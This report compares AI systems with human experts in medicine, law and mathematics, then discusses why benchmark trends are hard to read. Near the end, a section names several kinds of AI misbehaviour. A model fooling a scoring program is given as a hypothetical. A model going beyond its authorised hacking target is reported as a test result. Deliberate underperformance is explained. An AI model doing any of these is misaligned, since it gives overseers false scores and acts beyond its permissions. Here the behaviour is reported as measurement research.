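Medicine has the clearest comparisons. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. The 44 doctors without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. The other 53 answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their final score was 57.5%. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

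The 20-point gain probably overstates what GPT-5 would add in a hospital, because the doctors without AI had no reference material to consult. The doctors with AI also scored only 25.4% before they saw its suggestion, well below the other group, perhaps because they put less effort into an answer they knew they could change.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found a much smaller gap between doctors with AI and AI alone. They gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and point out disagreements, and the doctors scored close to the AI alone. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors with ordinary GPT-4 did no better than doctors without it, even though GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials, so the improvement probably came from how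 the doctors and the AI worked together.

In a third trial, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing those of CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites its sources.

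| Trial | AI model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 | 75% | 82% (doctor answers first), 85% (AI answers first) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from the trial's counts) |

AI helped the doctors in all three trials, and the AI alone scored highest in each, although the difference in Everett and colleagues' trial was small enough to be due to chance. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes another trial in which Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, saved doctors time on each case but did not make them more accurate.

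Written cases are also easier for an AI because somebody has already collected the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

In the largest trial with real patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI tool between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool checked their notes as they typed and warned them of possible mistakes. It used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

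Reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of the officers who had AI. But treatment failed for 2.2% of these officers' patients, compared with 2.0% of the other group's. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI, but the range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial followed patients for only 14 days and few treatments failed, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It did not test the AI working alone.

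All of these models are old by December 2026 standards. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that academic publishing is too slow for studies to cover current models. A newer model would probably raise the last column of the table more than the one before it, because doctors with AI benefit from a correct suggestion only if they accept it.

### How an expert can make a stronger system worse

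Chanda and colleagues' counts show where the doctors lost accuracy. The trial produced 736 answers.

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 answers, of which 467 stayed right | 48 answers, of which 31 stayed right |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 answers, of which 110 became right | 44 answers, of which none became right |

If the doctors had accepted CORA's answer every time, they would have got 644 questions right instead of 608. They avoided 31 of CORA's mistakes but got 67 questions wrong that CORA had right, mostly by keeping their own wrong answer. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have got 692 right, or 94%. So they had knowledge that CORA lacked, but they had difficulty telling which answer was right when the two differed.

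A short formula covers the general case. If an AI is right with probability p, and an expert corrects a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share f of its right answers, then:

accuracy of the expert with the AI = p + c(1 − p) − fp

In this trial, CORA was right 87.5% of the time (p), and the doctors caught about 34% of its mistakes (c) but changed about 10% of its right answers to wrong ones (f). To improve on CORA while catching the same share of mistakes, they would have had to spoil fewer than 4.8% of its right answers. If CORA had been right 98% of the time, the limit would have been 0.7%. A reviewer who caught the same share of mistakes and spoiled 3% of right answers would therefore improve the first system's results but worsen the second's. As models become more accurate, experts have to spoil a much smaller share of right answers to improve on them.

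In these trials, doctors lost more by trusting AI too little than by trusting it too much. In 178 cases in the kidney trial, GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis to doctors who had missed it, and they finished with the right answer in only 85. Wrong suggestions led doctors to give up only one of the 69 answers they had right at first. In Kenya, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel thought their decision was unjustified in 71.6%. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice find some aversion to such advice, and that the most expert decision-makers show it most strongly.

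Too much trust can still be dangerous in particular cases. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor deferred to CORA in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support its answer, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that explanations also made wrong predictions more convincing, so clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

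*AutoAnalysis*, a much larger review, seems to contradict this. It found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself. Both findings make sense if explanations persuade people to accept whatever the AI suggests, which helps when the AI is usually right and hurts when it's wrong.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare studies with different scoring systems. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone in the same experiment.

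The second figure is based on only the 171 results that included AI alone, less than a tenth of the total. It may also be slightly too pessimistic, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, the one with the higher score has usually had some luck, and the study compares the pair's joint score with that higher score. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and read the papers and checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but their results closely match those of their 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different papers.

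*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 2024 results by who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. If that pattern holds, experts stop adding accuracy around the time AI overtakes them, at least on tasks where both try to answer the same question.

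Experts may still add something if they divide the work with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that did this may have differed in other ways. In the diagnostic study that HospiMedica describes, the AI did better when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when an image had unusual features or marks unrelated to the disease. If a clinic could reliably identify unusual images, it could send those to a doctor and leave the rest to the AI.

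An expert and an AI also need to reach their answers independently, because a second opinion that copies the first gives a doctor confidence without adding information. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it saw them before answering, compared with 3% when it answered first.

### Trials in legal work

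Trials of AI in legal work usually compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they rarely show whether the person improves on the AI. The participants are also often students. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial in which about 100 law students wrote a memo from a set of legal sources. Those who used Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50–70% better memos and finished them faster. They also did better on a later task that everyone completed without AI, which is some evidence that using AI doesn't immediately weaken a person's reasoning.

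At the end, every student used Gemini to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong drafts got worse. This is the reverse of the medical results, because here the AI worsened the work of people who were better than it.

In other trials, the benefit depended on the tool. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students did better work both with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons step by step, and with a tool that looks up legal sources. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) lists earlier trials in which AI mostly saved time. For instance, highlighting the important passages of a legal complaint cut students' reading time by 30% without lowering quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. In the paper's own trial, people reviewing debt cases in which the defendant never responded were faster and more accurate with a purpose-built AI assistant.

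The best evidence comparing lawyers with AI working alone comes from Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. For *VLAIR*, the company gave 200 questions on US law to practising lawyers and four AI products in 2025. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports that the products were accurate 80% of the time and the lawyers 71%, but the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. A law firm could use that result to decide which questions to give to its lawyers, which would probably work better than having them review every answer.

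In drafting contracts, lawyers were also better at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side, according to LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025). In one task, only the lawyer correctly copied the parties' details from a screenshot. Today's models may well be able to read the screenshot, but it is much harder to test whether they can judge which concessions a client would regret.

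Judging court cases raises a different problem, since people disagree about what a good judge does, and more accurate models won't settle that disagreement. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated two experiments in which real judges had decided invented cases, using a language model in place of the judges. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges had, and its decisions resembled those of law students. It outperformed the experts if a judge's job is to apply the law as written, but the result suggests it was no better than a student if the job includes knowing when strict application would be unjust.

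### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a program can do most of the checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the problem had attracted Alpöge since he was a student. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So Alpöge chose the problem and much of the route, and both he and Claude contributed ideas.

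The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. A mathematician who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it all. Lean's check was enough for the field to accept the result almost at once. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its main library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's "full confidence" that it is correct.

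Lean checks the reasoning in a proof, but not whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that experts still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. If someone had defined one of the functions wrongly, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. Checking this takes expertise, but it involves a small number of definitions instead of 17 million lines.

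The proof also left mathematicians with the large job of working out why the hypothesis is true, which Lean doesn't do. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read. It reached more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean's check is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but many mathematicians want an explanation, and so far there isn't one that an expert can follow.

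Alpöge's role doesn't show that AI needed an expert to find the proof, because a single success has no comparison group. Anthropic could test this by giving Claude other open problems, some with a specialist's guidance, some with guidance from a mathematician in another field and some with none. The results would show how much of the guidance has to come from an expert.

Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean, so a person had to catch GPT-6 Astra's faulty setting in Epoch AI's trial. But much of this expertise can be written down. A laboratory could require its AI to repeat every experiment before accepting an improvement as real, as the best experts in TasteVal did. Experts would then set the rules, which takes far less time than reviewing every result.

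*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several reasons why having people review all of an AI's work tends to fail. People become less vigilant after seeing many accurate results, so a scientist who has approved 200 correct analyses in a row is poorly prepared to notice an error in the next one. Reviewers also step in when the AI is already doing better than they would, and miss the unfamiliar cases where their help is needed.

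### When checking is worth the cost

Even if an expert's review makes an AI's work more accurate, it may take more time than it saves. A simple model compares two ways of doing a task. In the first, an expert does the task alone, which takes time H. In the second, an AI tries first, then the expert spends time R reviewing the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. If the AI succeeds with probability p and its running time is negligible, the second way takes R + (1 − p)H on average, so it saves time whenever R is less than pH.

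Patwardhan and colleagues used this model to estimate how much time AI saves on GDPval. The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the AI's work took 109 minutes. The AI therefore has to succeed in at least 27% of attempts to save time. The estimate counts an attempt as a success if the AI's work beats the human's.

| Model's success rate | Speed compared with an expert alone | Where the figure comes from |
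|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 0.87 times | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 1.12 times | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| 74% | about 1.9 times | calculated from the same times |
| 100% | about 3.7 times | calculated from the same times |

GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a professional, but after review and repairs it saved only about a tenth of the expert's time. If the expert let it try again after each failure, the work was done 1.39 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the work less than four times as fast if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes from reviewing less, and employers have a strong incentive to stop reviewing once the model seems good enough.

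The estimate is probably too low for GPT-5, because many of the deliverables that lost were still acceptable, and an expert would often repair a poor one instead of starting again. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time spent reviewing people's work, which usually needs review too. However, they assume that the reviewer notices every failure, and the dermatologists did not.

Reviewing a result is worthwhile as long as the review costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent. Those losses equal the chance of an error (1 − p, where p is the chance that the result is correct), times the share of errors the reviewer catches, times the loss from an error that gets through. Suppose a review costs $100 and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $10,000. The review breaks even when 100 = (1 − p) × 0.8 × 10,000, so the employer saves money by dropping it only if p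 is above 98.75%.

| Loss per error | Success rate needed if reviewers catch 80% of errors | Success rate needed if they catch 34% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 87.5% | 70.6% |
| $10,000 | 98.75% | 97.1% |
| $100,000 | 99.875% | 99.7% |

The last column uses the share of CORA's errors that the dermatologists avoided. An employer can more easily do without reviewers who miss most of the errors. The calculation also leaves out the correct AI answers that a reviewer changes to wrong ones. If each of those costs as much as an AI error, the dermatologists' review of CORA would have caused a net loss even if it had been free.

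The required success rates differ so much that one model could work unsupervised on routine invoices while an expert still checked everything it wrote about a merger. They are also hard to verify, and METR reports time horizons only for success rates up to 80%. To be reasonably sure that a model's error rate is below 1.25%, an employer would need about 240 correct results in a row, all checked by an expert. A new model might need the same trial. Employers will therefore need some expert checking to learn when they can stop, though they could check a sample instead of all the work.

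An AI's own reliability matters less in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean makes its reasoning easy to check and catches practically every logical error. No comparable checker exists for a diagnosis, so the AI itself has to be reliable.

### Needs that better AI would not remove

Some reasons for having an expert have little to do with accuracy. A doctor can press on a patient's abdomen, notice that he is frightened and ask a question that isn't on the form. The Kenyan tool could only check what the clinical officers had typed, so it couldn't account for symptoms that nobody recorded. Better models can ask patients more questions, and cameras and sensors can collect more data, but someone, who may not need to be a doctor, still has to examine the patient or perform the operation.

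Law and payment are harder obstacles because improving a model doesn't directly remove them. epocrates points out that American medicine has no way of paying for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules are based on a human supervising. If an unsupervised AI harmed a patient, it would be unclear who should be held responsible. In law, a general counsel quoted by LawNext says every lawyer has a duty to review AI work. That duty doesn't end when the AI becomes more accurate than the lawyer.

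Trust and legitimacy matter too. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who runs the American Medical Association, insists that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubts that someone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He could be wrong about what patients want. *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) asks whether an AI's ruling could count fully as law even if the AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. The preferences of patients or litigants wouldn't settle that question. Someone who thinks that only people should rule citizens would still want a human judge even if the AI judged better.

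A natural reply is that lawmakers and insurers will change the rules once AI clearly does better without supervision, because keeping the expert will then lose lives or money. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA by the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, makes a similar argument. It predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in some medical tasks by 2030, and that supervision by doctors may then make care worse. Two of its four authors have commercial interests in medicine without doctors, and nearly all the evidence it cites comes from written or simulated cases, but its central claim fits the trials above.

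Mathematics supports the reply. Within a day of its announcement, mathematicians accepted a proof that no person could read, because they already trusted the program that had checked it. Pressure for change may be strongest where experts are scarce. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Many patients there may have no doctor to see instead of an unsupervised AI.

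Medicine gives less reason to expect rules to follow AI's performance closely. European regulators cleared Prof. Valmed for diagnosis, yet it made doctors no more accurate in the rheumatology trial. In a 2023 trial, GPT-4 alone scored well above doctors who had access to it, but three years later American payment rules still don't cover an AI working alone. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to the JAMA essay that medicine's long experience of trying to improve the quality of care is a reason for caution. The Kenyan trial is a good example, because the AI improved notes and treatment plans but did not clearly improve patients' health.

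Regulators can reasonably ask for evidence from real patients before they let an AI work alone, but nobody can collect that evidence directly until they allow it. Hospitals could collect some indirect evidence by having an AI record its decision on every case without showing it to the doctor. Researchers could then follow the patients for whom the AI and the doctor disagreed and check which was right. They wouldn't know what would have happened if those patients had received the AI's treatment, but many wrong diagnoses would become obvious within weeks.

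## What happens to a trend when tests become too easy and are replaced

A hospital that compared its doctors with an AI in 2026 and again in 2029 would be testing a different AI on different patients, and by then its doctors would probably be using AI themselves. Benchmarks share these problems, and they also become too easy. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, researchers write a harder test and scores start again near zero. Anyone tracking how fast AI is approaching expert level then has to combine results from two tests that measure different things into one trend.

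### From launch to saturation

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes how AI models outgrew MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. When the test came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. GPT-4.1 scored only a little higher in 2025, at 90.2%, and AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Anyone who looked only at MMLU would think AI had almost stopped improving after 2023, even though METR's time horizons were doubling every few months.

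GPQA Diamond is now in the same state. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" in May, and in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra in September, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0%. The test has 198 questions, so a score near 95% has a margin of error of about three points, and chance could explain most of those differences. All six models still score well above the PhD-level experts, whether the experts' score is taken as 81.2% or 69.7%. Saturation doesn't undo that result, but it hides differences between the models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both score 93.7% on GPQA Diamond, but 52.6% and 30.0% on Terminal-Bench Science, another test in the same table.

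AI models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems, about 14 months after its launch. At launch, most leading models solved none of the problems (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). The later records come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, The Decoder, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's launch table and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

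| Date | Best score | What someone might conclude from the chart |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 6.3% (o4-mini) | AI can hardly do this at all |
| Autumn 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | Progress is slow |
| Early 2026 | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Progress is speeding up |
| Spring 2026 | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | Progress is slowing down |
| September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra), then 100% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | AI has made a sudden leap |
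| Any later date | 100% at most | AI has stopped improving |

The slowdown in the spring was probably due in part to a faulty test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version released in June, for which Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If no model could get credit for those 19, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about three-fifths of that. The true limit was probably somewhat higher, because some faulty problems may still have been marked fairly. Part of the rise from 38% in the spring to 97.6% in September came from repairing the questions, so it overstates how much the models improved.

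Forecasts of when tests would saturate were also wrong. In the spring, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that Epoch expected FrontierMath to saturate "in the next year or two". The benchmark's hardest tier saturated in about half a year.

The replacement was ready before models had solved every problem on the old test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, introduced 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and has to write a proof that Lean accepts. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other leading models solved none. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the old test in the same month.

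Epoch chose only problems that mathematicians had not solved, so the 3% score doesn't show that AI is far below experts. Solving 2 of the 68 doesn't show that AI is better than mathematicians either, since nobody gave a specialist 72 hours on each problem. Researchers used to write tests that human experts could finish in several hours and do well on. A test made of unsolved problems can stay difficult for longer, but it doesn't show how AI compares with experts.

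The new test is already changing too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in one large release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch plans to leave out solved problems and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but it will also lower the scores because the remaining problems are likely to be the hardest.

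### How one scale can join different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to draw one line through all of this. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives each model a single number even though hardly any model has taken every test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has an ability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a:

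expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes, so raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

C, D and a are unknown at first, so a program looks for the values that best fit all the scores together. Suppose there are three models and two tests. Both tests have a slope of 0.1, and model B is set at 140 by convention.

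| | Old test | New test | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken | 120 |
| Model B | 88% | 12% | 140 |
| Model C | not taken | 50% | 160 |

B scored 88% on the old test, so its ability of 140 is 20 points above that test's difficulty, which must be 120. A scored 50% on the same test, so its ability is also 120. B scored 12% on the new test, so its ability is 20 points below that test's difficulty, which must be 160. C scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is also 160. A and C therefore have the same score, but C is 40 points ahead. Without B, nothing would connect the two tests, and C could be far ahead of A, level with it or behind it.

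The connecting model also has to score near the middle on both tests. If B had scored 98% on the old test, one more correct answer in a hundred would have moved A about 7 points further from it. At 88%, one more correct answer moves A by only 1 point. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

Even then, one connecting model isn't enough, because the example assumed the slopes. If the new test's slope were 0.2, B would be only 10 points below its difficulty, and C would be at 150 instead of 160. The same four scores would then imply half as much progress from B to C. Giving A the new test wouldn't help much. A should score about 2% with the first slope and 0.2% with the second, and those scores are hard to distinguish on a test of 100 questions. Another model with middling scores on both tests would help much more.

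The numbers on the ECI scale have no fixed practical meaning. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 for convenience, and its *FAQ* says absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". An employer can't tell from a score of 166 whether a model can draft a contract.

The scale has no expert level marked on it either, and adding one is difficult. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank both correctly. The lab therefore used four scales. On scientific knowledge, the leading models were above every human group, including committees of specialists. On abstract puzzles, experts were still ahead at the end of August. The position of a single "expert line" would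 therefore depend on the index's mix of puzzles and science questions.

The human levels are also less certain than the models' positions, because most human participants took only a few of the tests. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score, and four of the lab's ten runs placed some human groups at noticeably different levels.

### Can anyone say that progress is speeding up?

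Epoch says that a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that no existing measure of AI can support such a claim. Temperature has an interval scale, on which a step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as one from 20 to 30. According to Lewis, scores on AI tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If that's right, "accelerating" and "slowing" have no clear meaning for AI capability, because both compare the sizes of steps.

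Part of the argument concerns the S-shaped curve in the ECI formula, which determines how many points separate a score of 50% from one of 88%. Epoch chose this curve by convention. When its researchers tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the scores equally well. Lewis concedes that this makes little difference to the overall picture.

A more serious problem is that people write new tests to suit current models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The ECI began to rise faster in mid-2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared and researchers began writing many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis suspects that some of the acceleration came from testing models more heavily on what they had just learned to do. The formula can correct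 for steeper slopes only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts.

METR's chart bends upwards at about the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation. METR's suite combines several sets of tasks, and the bend comes where models had finished the easiest quarter, mostly tasks of a few seconds, and moved on to longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would produce the same bend. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration. Epoch suggested that recent training hadn't focused on the skill it measures, but Lewis's explanation fits equally well. Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", since a real acceleration would leave much the same pattern.

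METR measures tasks in human time, so "tasks twice as long" has a meaning outside the test, because an hour is a real unit with a real zero and employers pay for labour by the hour. But Lewis argues that ability isn't proportional to the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had 50% horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two models would be bigger than all the progress in AI before it, which almost nobody believes.

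Lewis thinks the exponential growth may come from how long people take rather than from AI, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder. A model that improves by equal steps in difficulty would then double its time horizon at every step. On METR's suite, each doubling means solving about another 6% of the tasks, or roughly 14. The hours also depend on who does the work. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals on tasks taken from METR's code.

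This also explains why the ECI and the time horizon agree so closely. Epoch estimated that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra should therefore equal about 3.2 doublings, and going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to a working week takes about 3.5 doublings. But both measures mostly count how many tasks a model gets right, and they cover similar work, so their agreement is weak evidence that either measures general ability.

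Lewis's objection applies strongly to claims about acceleration but much less to claims about dates. Stretching an axis changes the shape of a curve but not when a model reaches a fixed score. If professionals complete 80% of a set of 40-hour tasks, the date on which a model first matches them is the same whether the chart shows hours, doublings or ECI points.

The scale does matter for predicting that date. Suppose a model's horizon rises from 5 hours to 10 in four months. It will reach 40 hours eight months later if it keeps doubling, but two years later if it keeps gaining 5 hours every four months. The only reason to extrapolate by doubling is a practical one: METR's results have stayed close to a steady doubling for several years. As Moss showed, other curves also fit those past results.

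### One model with two scores

Changing the AI system being tested can affect a trend as much as changing the questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. When it launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

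ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, had used two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long sessions, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model could do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
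|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Cutting the effort from maximum to low reduces the score by 45 points with the standard harness but by less than one point with the other. Someone who tested the model only at low effort in the standard harness might conclude that it was bad at unfamiliar games. The better result was also cheaper, since its maximum-effort run cost about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

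Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness is the same for all companies' models, so it is better for comparing them with one another. There is a good case for using the changed harness to compare models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute earlier. Mixing the two distorts a trend. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its footnote about the changed harness mentions only Astra. If Sol ran in the standard harness, the like-for-like increase was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

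The human standard for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of moves among those who finished. Astra used fewer moves than that on 96% of the levels. It therefore did better than the typical member of the public who finished, but nobody measured how experienced puzzle-solvers would do.

AgentWiki's *FrontierMath* gives another example of what surrounding software can add. On Tier 4, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which coordinates several AI agents, scored 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%. Better software around an unchanged model does make a better product, but forecasters shouldn't count that gain as an improvement in the model, because a large improvement in the software may be possible only once.

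### Leaked questions, cheating and hidden ability

Old questions can also make a model look better than it is. ExploitBench measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have learned about the flaws in training, OpenAI made a second version using flaws from the previous three months.

| | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
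| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Leaks may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could be harder to exploit. Measured progress also depends on the version of the test, since Astra solved about a quarter more than Sol on the old flaws but seven times as much on the new ones. So a test with leaked or easy questions can overstate every model's ability while understating how quickly the models are improving.

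FrontierMath was also open to suspicion because OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch checked for an advantage by comparing results on the problems OpenAI could see with results on those it couldn't. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

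Cheating has a similar effect. If a model solves 40% of a test honestly and fools the scoring program on a tenth of the rest, it scores 46%. A better and more honest successor that solves 44% will then look worse. Models do differ in how often they break the rules. When OpenAI gave models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

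A model could also score below its ability, so a low score is good evidence of inability only if the model did its best. Suppose a new model can complete 40 of 100 coding tasks, but quietly does worse work when the tasks are described in a certain way and completes only 30. If its predecessor completed 30 while doing its best, a chart of scores on tasks described that way would show no progress. Researchers can look for this by giving a model the same tasks under several descriptions, but they can't try every possible description.

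### Experts are changing too

The people in these comparisons work differently than they did a few years ago. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from researchers being more open about using AI, but a survey of what mathematicians achieve in a year now partly measures what AI contributed.

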